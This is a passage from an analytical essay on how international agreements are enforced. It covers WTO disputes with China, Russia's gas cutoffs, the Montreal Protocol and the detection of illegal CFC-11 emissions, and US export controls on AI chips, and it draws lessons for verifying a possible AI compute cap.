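The retaliation may not exceed the trade the winning country is losing, and it does not compensate for losses during the case. Iklé would have said that it restores the balance without punishing the violator. A government can therefore profit from breaking a rule for several years and then stop.

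Other WTO members had filed 49 complaints against China by the end of 2022, often several about the same measure. The United States, a member since the WTO began in 1995, had faced more than 150. James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, reviewed 22 completed disputes with China in 2018. In every dispute except one that the complainant dropped, China had taken some step to open its market. That is a weak test of compliance, but no complainant obtained permission to retaliate against China in its first 20 years as a member. China obtained permission to retaliate against the United States in 2019 and again in 2022.

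The United States has not always changed its rules after losing a trade case either. After Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay Brazilian cotton growers $147 million a year and kept the subsidies for the time being.

### The rare-earths case

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and batteries. In 2010 China mined more than 90% of the world's supply and cut its export quota by about 40%. That September, shipments to Japan stalled after the Japanese coast guard arrested a Chinese fishing captain near islands that both countries claim. China denied ordering an embargo. Prices outside China rose to several times their earlier level.

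The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO about China's export quotas and taxes on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | The three complainants request talks |
| July 2012 | The WTO sets up a panel |
| March 2014 | The panel rules against China |
| August 2014 | The Appellate Body upholds the ruling |
| January 2015 | China ends the export quotas |
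| May 2015 | China ends the export taxes |

The taxes were easy to challenge because rare earths were not among the 84 products on which China had kept the right to tax exports. The quotas were harder to judge. WTO rules generally forbid them, but a member may restrict exports to conserve a natural resource if it also restricts production or consumption at home. China argued that mining had caused terrible pollution and was running down its reserves. The panel accepted that China could protect its environment but found that the quotas favoured Chinese manufacturers, who could still buy the metals at lower prices and without the export restrictions, whereas a real conservation policy would have limited them too.

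China disagreed with the ruling but met the deadline. A one-party state gave up a policy that served its industries because foreign judges ruled against it, which looks like a clear success for adjudication.

However, the quotas had lost much of their value by then. High prices had led companies to reopen a mine in California and expand production in Australia, while manufacturers learned to use less. By 2012 Chinese exporters were not filling their quotas. In Downs's terms, ending the quotas in 2015 was a much shallower concession than it would have been in 2011. China also kept its limits on mining and its export licences, and most of the world's refining still took place there. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) describes manufacturers on three continents scrambling for supplies after China tightened its export controls in April 2025.

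### Paper compliance and subsidies

The legal scholar Timothy Webster used the phrase "paper compliance" in 2014 for China's habit of changing a rule that a panel had condemned without always changing the market it governed. In 2012, for example, a panel ruled that China was unfairly shutting foreign companies out of processing bank card payments. China issued new rules over the next few years, but American Express received a licence only in 2020 and Mastercard's joint venture only in 2023. By then Chinese customers mostly paid with their phones, through Alipay and WeChat.

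Subsidies are a bigger problem. Members must report theirs to the WTO, but China reported none from its local governments until 2016. CSIS researchers estimated in 2022 that China had spent at least 1.7% of its GDP on industrial policy in 2019, compared with about 0.4% in the United States. Much of the support consists of cheap loans from state banks and cheap materials from state companies. In 2011 the Appellate Body ruled that state ownership alone did not make a company part of the government under the subsidy rules. A complainant had to show that the company exercised government authority, which is difficult when its instructions may come privately from a Communist Party committee.

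Mark Wu, a Harvard law professor, argued in 2016 that WTO judges could handle many disputes with China but that the rules did not fit an economy in which party, state and companies were so closely connected. China could follow most individual rulings and still run the kind of economy that other members had expected the WTO to change. Those members had never written that expectation into a precise obligation.

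### Pressure outside the courtroom

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Over the following months China put duties of about 80% on Australian barley and up to about 200% on wine, and obstructed imports of coal, lobster, timber and other goods. The Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, which included critical news coverage and the call for an inquiry.

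Australia challenged China's barley and wine duties at the WTO. In 2023 it suspended the barley case while China reviewed the duties, and China removed them that August, before the panel published a ruling. China removed the wine duties in March 2024. The cases gave both governments a way to back down, though Australia's change of government in 2022 also helped. China had not obtained the political concessions it wanted, partly because Australia could sell most of the affected goods elsewhere and China still needed Australian iron ore.

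Trade rules helped Lithuania less. In November 2021 it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", which Beijing regarded as a step towards recognising the island as a separate state. Lithuanian exporters soon could not clear Chinese customs, and foreign companies said they were pressured to stop using Lithuanian parts. The European Union complained to the WTO in January 2022, but China had published no order for a panel to examine. The EU suspended the case two years later and let it lapse in January 2025. Only about 1% of Lithuania's exports had gone to China, so it could withstand the losses and keep the office's name.

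The United States did more damage to the court itself. Washington blocked the appointment of new judges to the Appellate Body, complaining that it exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines. By December 2019 only one judge was left, and an appeal requires three. Since then, a losing government has been able to stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States did this in 2020, after a panel found that the tariffs Donald Trump had placed on Chinese goods broke the rules.

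In 2020 China and the EU joined other WTO members in a voluntary arrangement that uses arbitrators for appeals. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled against China in a dispute with the EU over patent lawsuits. On trade appeals, China has accepted more outside judgement than the United States, which has not joined the arrangement.

### Fifty years of Russian gas

In 1963 Egon Bahr, an adviser to West Berlin mayor Willy Brandt, proposed "change through rapprochement" with the communist East. Brandt pursued the idea as chancellor, and in 1970 West German companies agreed to supply steel pipes in exchange for Soviet gas. Germans later called the economic side of the policy *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. Ronald Reagan tried to stop a larger pipeline in the early 1980s, but European governments went ahead. Soviet gas kept arriving through some of the worst years of the Cold War, and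 many Germans concluded that Moscow valued its reputation as a reliable supplier.

Russia was less reliable with its neighbours. It cut off gas to Ukraine during disputes over price and debts in 2006 and 2009, and the second dispute left parts of south-eastern Europe short of gas for about two weeks in midwinter. Germany backed Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea that bypassed Ukraine and opened in 2011. In 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, European companies agreed to help build a second one. These pipelines increased trade between Germany and Russia but made Russia less dependent on Ukraine's pipelines. That dependence had given Moscow a reason not to wreck Ukraine. This resembles Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's finding that trade with others can reduce what two states lose by fighting each other.

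In 2021 the EU got about 45% of its imported gas from Russia, and Germany got more than half. Russia sent about three-quarters of its gas exports to Europe. Both sides depended on this trade, but Europe would feel a cutoff sooner. European homes and factories could run short of gas within one winter, while Russia earned far more from oil than from gas and could rely on its oil income for years. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas exporter, also ran one of Germany's largest gas storage sites and left it nearly empty that autumn.

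### The cuts of 2022

Germany halted approval of the second Nord Stream pipeline on 22 February 2022, two days before the full invasion of Ukraine. Putin then demanded that "unfriendly" countries pay for gas in roubles. In April Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused, and it soon did the same to Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark. It reduced the flow through the first Nord Stream pipeline to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, and stopped it around the end of August. The company blamed turbine repairs and sanctions. Saboteurs blew up three of the four Nord Stream pipes in September.

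European gas prices peaked in August at more than ten times their usual level. EU governments set aside over €600 billion to protect households and businesses, and Germany had to nationalise Uniper, its biggest gas importer. But Europe did not run out of gas. Consumers used less, Norway and the United States sold more, and Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December after less than a year of work.

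High prices gave Russia a record trade surplus in 2022, but losses followed. Its gas fields in western Siberia had no pipeline to China, so most of the gas that had gone to Europe could not be redirected. Gazprom reported a loss of about 629 billion roubles for 2023, its first annual loss in more than 20 years. Gas transit through Ukraine ended in January 2025, and a year later the EU adopted a law to phase out its remaining imports of Russian gas by late 2027.

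Russia used its chokepoint over Europe's gas supply once, at great cost to Europe, and lost most of the market. The cut-off did not end Europe's support for Ukraine. Earlier, the prospect of losing this trade had not stopped Russia from invading Ukraine.

One reason may be that Europe had not made the threat credible. After Russia took Crimea in 2014, European governments imposed limited sanctions and kept buying gas. Putin could reasonably have expected something similar in 2022. The groups that profited from the trade were also badly placed to restrain him. German industrial companies lobbied their own government, but Gazprom's managers depended on the Kremlin and could not lobby it in the same way.

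Copeland might point to Europe's plans to burn less gas, which gave Russia a reason to use its leverage while it still had it. That could help explain the timing of the gas cuts. It does not explain the invasion very well, since Putin justified the war mostly by claiming that Ukraine was historically part of Russia and that NATO was a threat. If he believed this, he was prepared to lose gas revenue to act on it.

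### Which promises trade protects

China followed many WTO rulings on a specific tax, quota or licence. Complying cost a few industries some money and did not threaten the Communist Party's rule. The same rules bound other members, and China, as a huge exporter, wanted them to follow those rules. A panel could also state exactly what was wrong and set a deadline for China to fix it.

Trade was a much weaker restraint where territory was at stake. In 2016, in a case brought by the Philippines, an international tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. China called the ruling "null and void", although it was one of the Philippines' largest trading partners. Trade also failed to protect Hong Kong's autonomy. In 1984 China had promised Britain that it would preserve that autonomy for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2020, after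 huge protests in the city, Beijing imposed a national security law on it and accepted the loss of its special trade status with the United States.

WTO rules allow for this difference. A member may take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. Ukraine complained in 2016 that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to reach Central Asia. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review Russia's use of the exception, but accepted that use because relations between the two countries had amounted to an emergency since 2014. The United States maintains that no panel may question a member's judgement about its own security.

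The latest research strengthens the case that trade lowers the average risk of conflict. Feng and colleagues' method addresses the old problem of separating trade's effect on peace from peace's effect on trade. But their data end in 2014, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the recent trade conflict between the United States and China. An average over many pairs of states is also a poor guide to either case. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. If Copeland is right about expectations, that trade now restrains the two governments less than its size suggests.

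An AI agreement could still borrow the WTO's use of independent panels with fixed deadlines. Panels could decide whether a data centre counts towards a cap on compute, or whether a government has reported a chip sale properly. But a government could refuse to let a panel judge a dispute by calling the cap itself a matter of national security. The procedure would also be too slow for a serious breach. China kept its rare-earth quotas for almost three years after the complaint, and in that time a state training forbidden models might get everything it wanted from the breach.

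## The ozone treaty and China's hidden CFC emissions

Every member of the United Nations, including the United States and North Korea, has joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. This layer of the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The treaty's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift upward until sunlight breaks them apart, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Apart from a few exempted uses, rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

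The WTO allows trade penalties against members that break its rules, while the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions mainly to pressure countries that had not joined.

### Why nearly every state joined

As the economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), a treaty has to give states an incentive to join and comply, not just tell them how to behave. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), he describes how the ozone treaty did this.

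Developing countries got easier limits at first but eventually had to meet the same ones as rich countries. In 1990 rich countries also agreed to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals, so a poor country could join without being worse off. By 2009 they had put more than $2.5 billion into a fund for these costs.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced a trade ban. *Article 4*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990. The treaty also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Negotiators considered a ban on goods made using CFCs but not containing them, but experts thought it impractical.

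A simple example shows how the fund and the ban worked together. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 3 a year, and its foreign trade in CFCs and products containing them is worth 10. If it stays out, it loses its trade with members. If it joins, it loses its trade with the countries still outside. When members make up a share s of the market, joining pays if

10s ≥ 3 + 10(1 − s)

This holds once s reaches 65%, or 50% if the fund covers the cost of switching. Beyond that point, each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest. The treaty could take effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so outsiders faced a large bloc from the start.

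Members also had a selfish reason to enforce the ban. Without it, CFC production could have moved to non-members, whose cheaper goods would have undercut the members' own companies. This self-interest made the threat credible, and according to Policy Exchange, members never had to carry it out.

China joined the ozone treaty in 1991, after rich countries agreed to create the fund. India had planned to make and use more CFCs, but it joined in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking and the fund was offering money, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

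The treaty required less of rich countries than it might seem. American officials estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run, and that the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country acted. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that governments would have made many of the early cuts without a treaty. India is better evidence for Barrett's argument because it changed its plans.

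In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) contrasts the WTO, which has credible penalties, with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that gave countries little reason to join or comply. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target, and it later withdrew. Cutting carbon dioxide costs far more than replacing CFCs, so the treaty's design was only part of the problem. Still, these two liberal democracies avoided Kyoto's limits, even though dozens of autocracies had accepted limits under the Montreal Protocol.

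### Russia's missed deadline

A member that cannot meet its obligations under the ozone treaty can report itself. A committee of ten members then looks into the reasons and recommends a response. The full membership can offer help, issue a warning or, as a last resort, suspend privileges such as trade with other members.

In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned that they might miss their obligations, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* records. Russia's economy had shrunk sharply since the Soviet collapse, and its factories had little money for new equipment. The other members supported financial help but made it "contingent" on further progress. They also asked Russia for detailed trade data and told it to limit its CFC exports largely to other former Soviet republics.

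Russia cut its CFC consumption by 41%, from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 tonnes in 1996, weighted by harm to ozone, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. It was still in breach and expected to remain so until at least 2000. The World Bank then organised a fund to compensate Russian producers for closing their plants, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects. The head of the UN Environment Programme said closing the plants would remove half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Russia ended production in December 2000, almost five years late.

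The export limits mattered because CFCs were scarce and expensive in countries that had stopped making them. Smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which companies could still trade. In 1997 members agreed on a new rule, *Article 4A* in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text. Countries that missed the deadline for ending production also had to ban exports of used and recycled CFCs, except those sent to be destroyed.

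Chayes and Chayes could cite Russia as a state that needed money more than punishment. But the donors tied their money to results, and the trade limits made delay less profitable, which also fits the enforcement school. The case provides little evidence about detection, because Russia had announced the problem itself and needed the other members' help.

### Reading a breach in the air

The ozone treaty has no international inspectors. Each government reports how much of each chemical its companies make, import and export. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in foam insulation. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking it for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk.

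Scientists can check such reports because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world. They measure it at remote stations and use a simple balance:

yearly change in the atmosphere = emissions − destruction by sunlight

The atmosphere held about 5.9 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the 2000s. Sunlight destroys about 1/57.5 of it each year, or roughly 103,000 tonnes. The total was falling by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have been about 53,000 tonnes a year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used a fuller model and estimated 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012.

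After 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell only about half as fast as before. The model gave emissions of 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000. But a change in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could also have slowed the fall, because sunlight destroys CFC-11 only at high altitude. Simulations of recent weather suggested that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase.

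Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, and in the simulations it grew only when emissions did. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air samples with extra CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. The researchers had not seen this pattern for CFC-11 before 2013.

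Old foam was an unlikely source, because its leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. Emissions from demolition should also have risen first in rich countries, which had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions had fallen. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the increase in CFC-11 emissions mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations recorded short rises in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them. The researchers ran weather models backwards to see where the air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions best matched the measurements.

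Eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The agency, a campaign group, had investigated Chinese foam makers in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11. The New York Times reported similar findings. CFC-11 was cheap and worked well. From 2013 the treaty also limited a replacement that many Chinese foam makers used, which probably made CFC-11 more attractive.

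The stations could detect emissions from only part of China, home to about 35% of its population. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the global increase, because large parts of the world have no suitable stations nearby. The Conversation (2019) called for more stations so that scientists could trace future breaches sooner. The University of Bristol later quoted a researcher who said that members were starting to expand coverage.

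### China's response and the fall in emissions

Chinese officials inspected foam makers and chemical plants and closed some illegal production sites. They reported seizing amounts of CFC-11 that were tiny compared with the emissions scientists had measured. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed a foam company's manager for ten months, reportedly the first such sentence in China. The treaty's members discussed the emissions at their annual meetings but never formally found China in breach.

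Two scientific papers published together in February 2021 measured what happened next. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs many of the remote stations, gives these estimates:

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
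| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The ranges for the global totals overlap, but scientists know the change between years more precisely than the totals, because an error in the gas's assumed lifetime would affect every year's estimate in a similar way. They estimate that annual global emissions fell by 17,000 ± 7,000 tonnes. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of that fall.

Emissions began to rise around 2013. Montzka's team presented the odd measurements at conferences in 2016 but had not yet ruled out a change in the atmosphere as the cause. The team published its case for illegal production in May 2018, about five years after the rise began. By 2019, emissions were back to their earlier level.

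Some of the improvement may have come before publication, so publication may not deserve all the credit for ending the breach. Emissions of two related chemicals, one used to make CFC-11 and the other a common by-product, suggest that production in eastern China fell during 2017 and 2018. By then China had begun a broad crackdown on polluting factories. The publicity probably helped, since it gave officials a specific gas and industry to look for.

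Much of the illegal CFC-11 has not yet reached the air. NOAA estimates that unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 held in foam and equipment worldwide, and this will leak out over decades. Even so, the breach ended soon enough to avoid substantially delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

Since then, measurements of other chemicals have been harder to interpret. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated that the region still released 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient of CFC-11. The treaty bans uses of carbon tetrachloride that release it into the air but allows factories to turn it into other products, so the emissions do not prove that anyone is making CFC-11. The treaty also lets factories make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline*, published in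 2024, suggests that unreported production of this kind is growing. Permitted uses can hide cheating, much as vaccine work hid the Soviet biological programme.

### Why this breach was easier to end

The available evidence suggests that private firms produced the CFC-11 in violation of Chinese law. Local officials may have tolerated some of these firms, but there is no good evidence that Beijing ordered or wanted the production. The government had banned CFC-11 production and in 1999 had accepted $150 million from the treaty's fund to close the country's CFC factories. It could therefore shut the illegal plants without reversing its own policy or admitting that it had lied.

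Other governments often cannot tell at first whether a firm is hiding from its own government or acting with its approval. They can learn more from how that government responds when they show it the evidence. China closed plants, and emissions fell within about a year of the first paper. The Soviet Union took six years to admit that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty. But Beijing had much less to lose than Moscow, because foam makers could switch to legal chemicals at modest cost and CFC-11 gave China no military advantage.

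The evidence was also public. Independent scientists had gathered it outside China, and researchers in any country could check it, so Beijing could not easily dismiss the findings as a rival's propaganda. By contrast, much of the American evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile was secret.

A compute cap would lack some of these advantages. An AI company that secretly exceeded the cap would release no identifiable gas, and remote sensors might find its data centre without showing what the chips were computing. A five-year delay in detection would also be far more serious. Ozone damage builds up slowly and the atmosphere can recover, but in five years the company could train several generations of models, which its government might want.

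The inducements to join would also work less well on the largest AI powers. A trade ban works when most of the market is already inside the treaty. A ban could push smaller states to join a compute agreement that the United States and China had both accepted. If either country stayed out, it would still have a large domestic market and could sell chips or rent computing power to other countries.

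## Control of AI chips as a means of pressure

The ozone treaty's trade ban was effective because its members made up most of the market. The United States and a few allies hold an even stronger position in AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has used this position to keep the best chips out of China, and in 2025 China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths that Western factories need. No AI agreement governs either set of controls, but access to chips could in principle be used to reward a state for complying with such an agreement.

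### Who holds the chokepoints

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips and pays others to make them. A factory uses lithography machines to print circuits on a silicon wafer with light, then cuts the wafer into processors. Each processor is packaged beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it working. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names the firms that dominate each step.

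| Step | Dominant suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (the first two), United States |

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the light in the best older machines, so it can print much finer patterns. A factory without EUV can expose the same layer several times with the older light, but this is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes processors for Huawei this way.

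Micron is the only American company in the table. Washington can put pressure on the others because they rely on American parts, software and customers. ASML, for example, makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. The United States also claims legal authority over many foreign goods that contain American technology. This leverage is the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described. It works best when allied governments cooperate, but their companies lose sales as a result. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that China will provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year.

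### From a ban to licensed sales

The US rules of October 2022 required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the tools for making advanced chips, and officials would normally refuse one. Chinese factories could still have bought tools from the Dutch company ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron, so Washington pressed both governments to impose controls too. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment from July 2023. The Netherlands, which had never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, began requiring licences that September for the more advanced models of ASML's older DUV machines.

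Nvidia responded to each American limit by designing a chip that fell just below it. After Washington tightened the limits in October 2023, the company offered China the H20. The H20 does about 15% as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 but reads its memory faster, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

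In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

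Many of the chips never arrived, because Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese processors and restricted imports. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any, by renting time on them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department used to hold that renting out computing power fell outside export rules because the customer received no goods, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The department reversed this position on 16 November 2026.

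Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China or another restricted country. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

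12,000,000 / (1,980 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

At 40% efficiency, 760 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, roughly a tenth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. A small Chinese company can therefore keep renting chips without a licence, but a laboratory would need one to rent enough to train a leading model.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for smuggling. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre will not disclose its customers, the law presumes that its supplier knows of a forbidden use (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI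 Chips* (2026)).

Washington was divided over the rule. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. The rule may face a legal challenge because the bureau had earlier asked Congress for a law giving it this power.

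### What the controls have achieved

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the American research institute Epoch AI, estimates that about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. It also calculates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

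Chinese factories have not filled the gap. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing fast. Memory is now a more serious shortage for Huawei than processors. Huawei had been drawing on a stock of processors made by TSMC, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon be able to make enough for it.

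Smuggling has made up part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. One starts from indictments and news investigations of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each sells. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power). Together they suggest about 660,000 by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, but the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling goes undetected.

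Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a wide range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. If the figure is near the top of that range, the controls mostly determined where Chinese companies did their computing before November 2026.

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the chip figures might suggest. According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the website *US vs China*, the gap between the two countries' best models was 2.7 percentage points in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The 2026 figure probably understates the gap, because it seems to come from a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. Researchers at Epoch AI combined many harder tests and estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind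 on average since 2023.

Chinese laboratories can get close to the frontier with fewer chips because they can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. Compute matters more for running many experiments at once and serving hundreds of millions of users. Compute is still a constraint. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

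### Checking where a chip is

The simplest way to find smuggled chips is to count them, much as the IAEA does with plutonium. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. No court has ruled on where they went.

An automatic check would use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

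greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further from the server than it is, but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer.

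A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet or try to extract its key. If the chip stopped responding, the authorities would at least know which one to look for. But the check shows only where a chip is, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it. Finding out what the chip was computing would require other methods.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some check of this kind on exported AI chips. The draft allows inspections, statements from companies or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's main association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately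 that the company could meet them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 version allows "periodic" audits, so an owner might know when to hide chips or put them back. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement.

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Two related bills would go in with it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would push allies to restrict more chipmaking tools. Three days before the chip deal, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips.

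China has objected to chip tracking since at least July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip and cited American proposals for location checks. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The worry is reasonable even if the H20 had no backdoors, because a chip that regularly contacts a foreign server might also reveal how a laboratory is organised or accept a command to shut down. China's Foreign Ministry objects to the controls as a whole. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), its spokesman accuses Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" Chinese industry.

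### Rare earths and the truce

In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. China issued licences slowly, and within weeks carmakers in several countries had to stop some production lines. In May the United States cut off Chinese customers' access to chip-design software. By July China was approving more magnet exports, and the United States had restored access to the software and allowed sales of the H20 chip again. Lutnick said publicly that the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets.

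In October China extended its licensing to more rare earths and to foreign products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material. This copied the American practice of controlling foreign goods that use American technology. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce.

| The United States agreed to | China agreed to |
|---|---|
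| Cut some tariffs | Suspend the October rare-earth rules |
| Suspend a rule extending export bans to companies that blacklisted firms mostly own | Suspend its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony |
| Suspend port fees on Chinese ships | Buy American soybeans |

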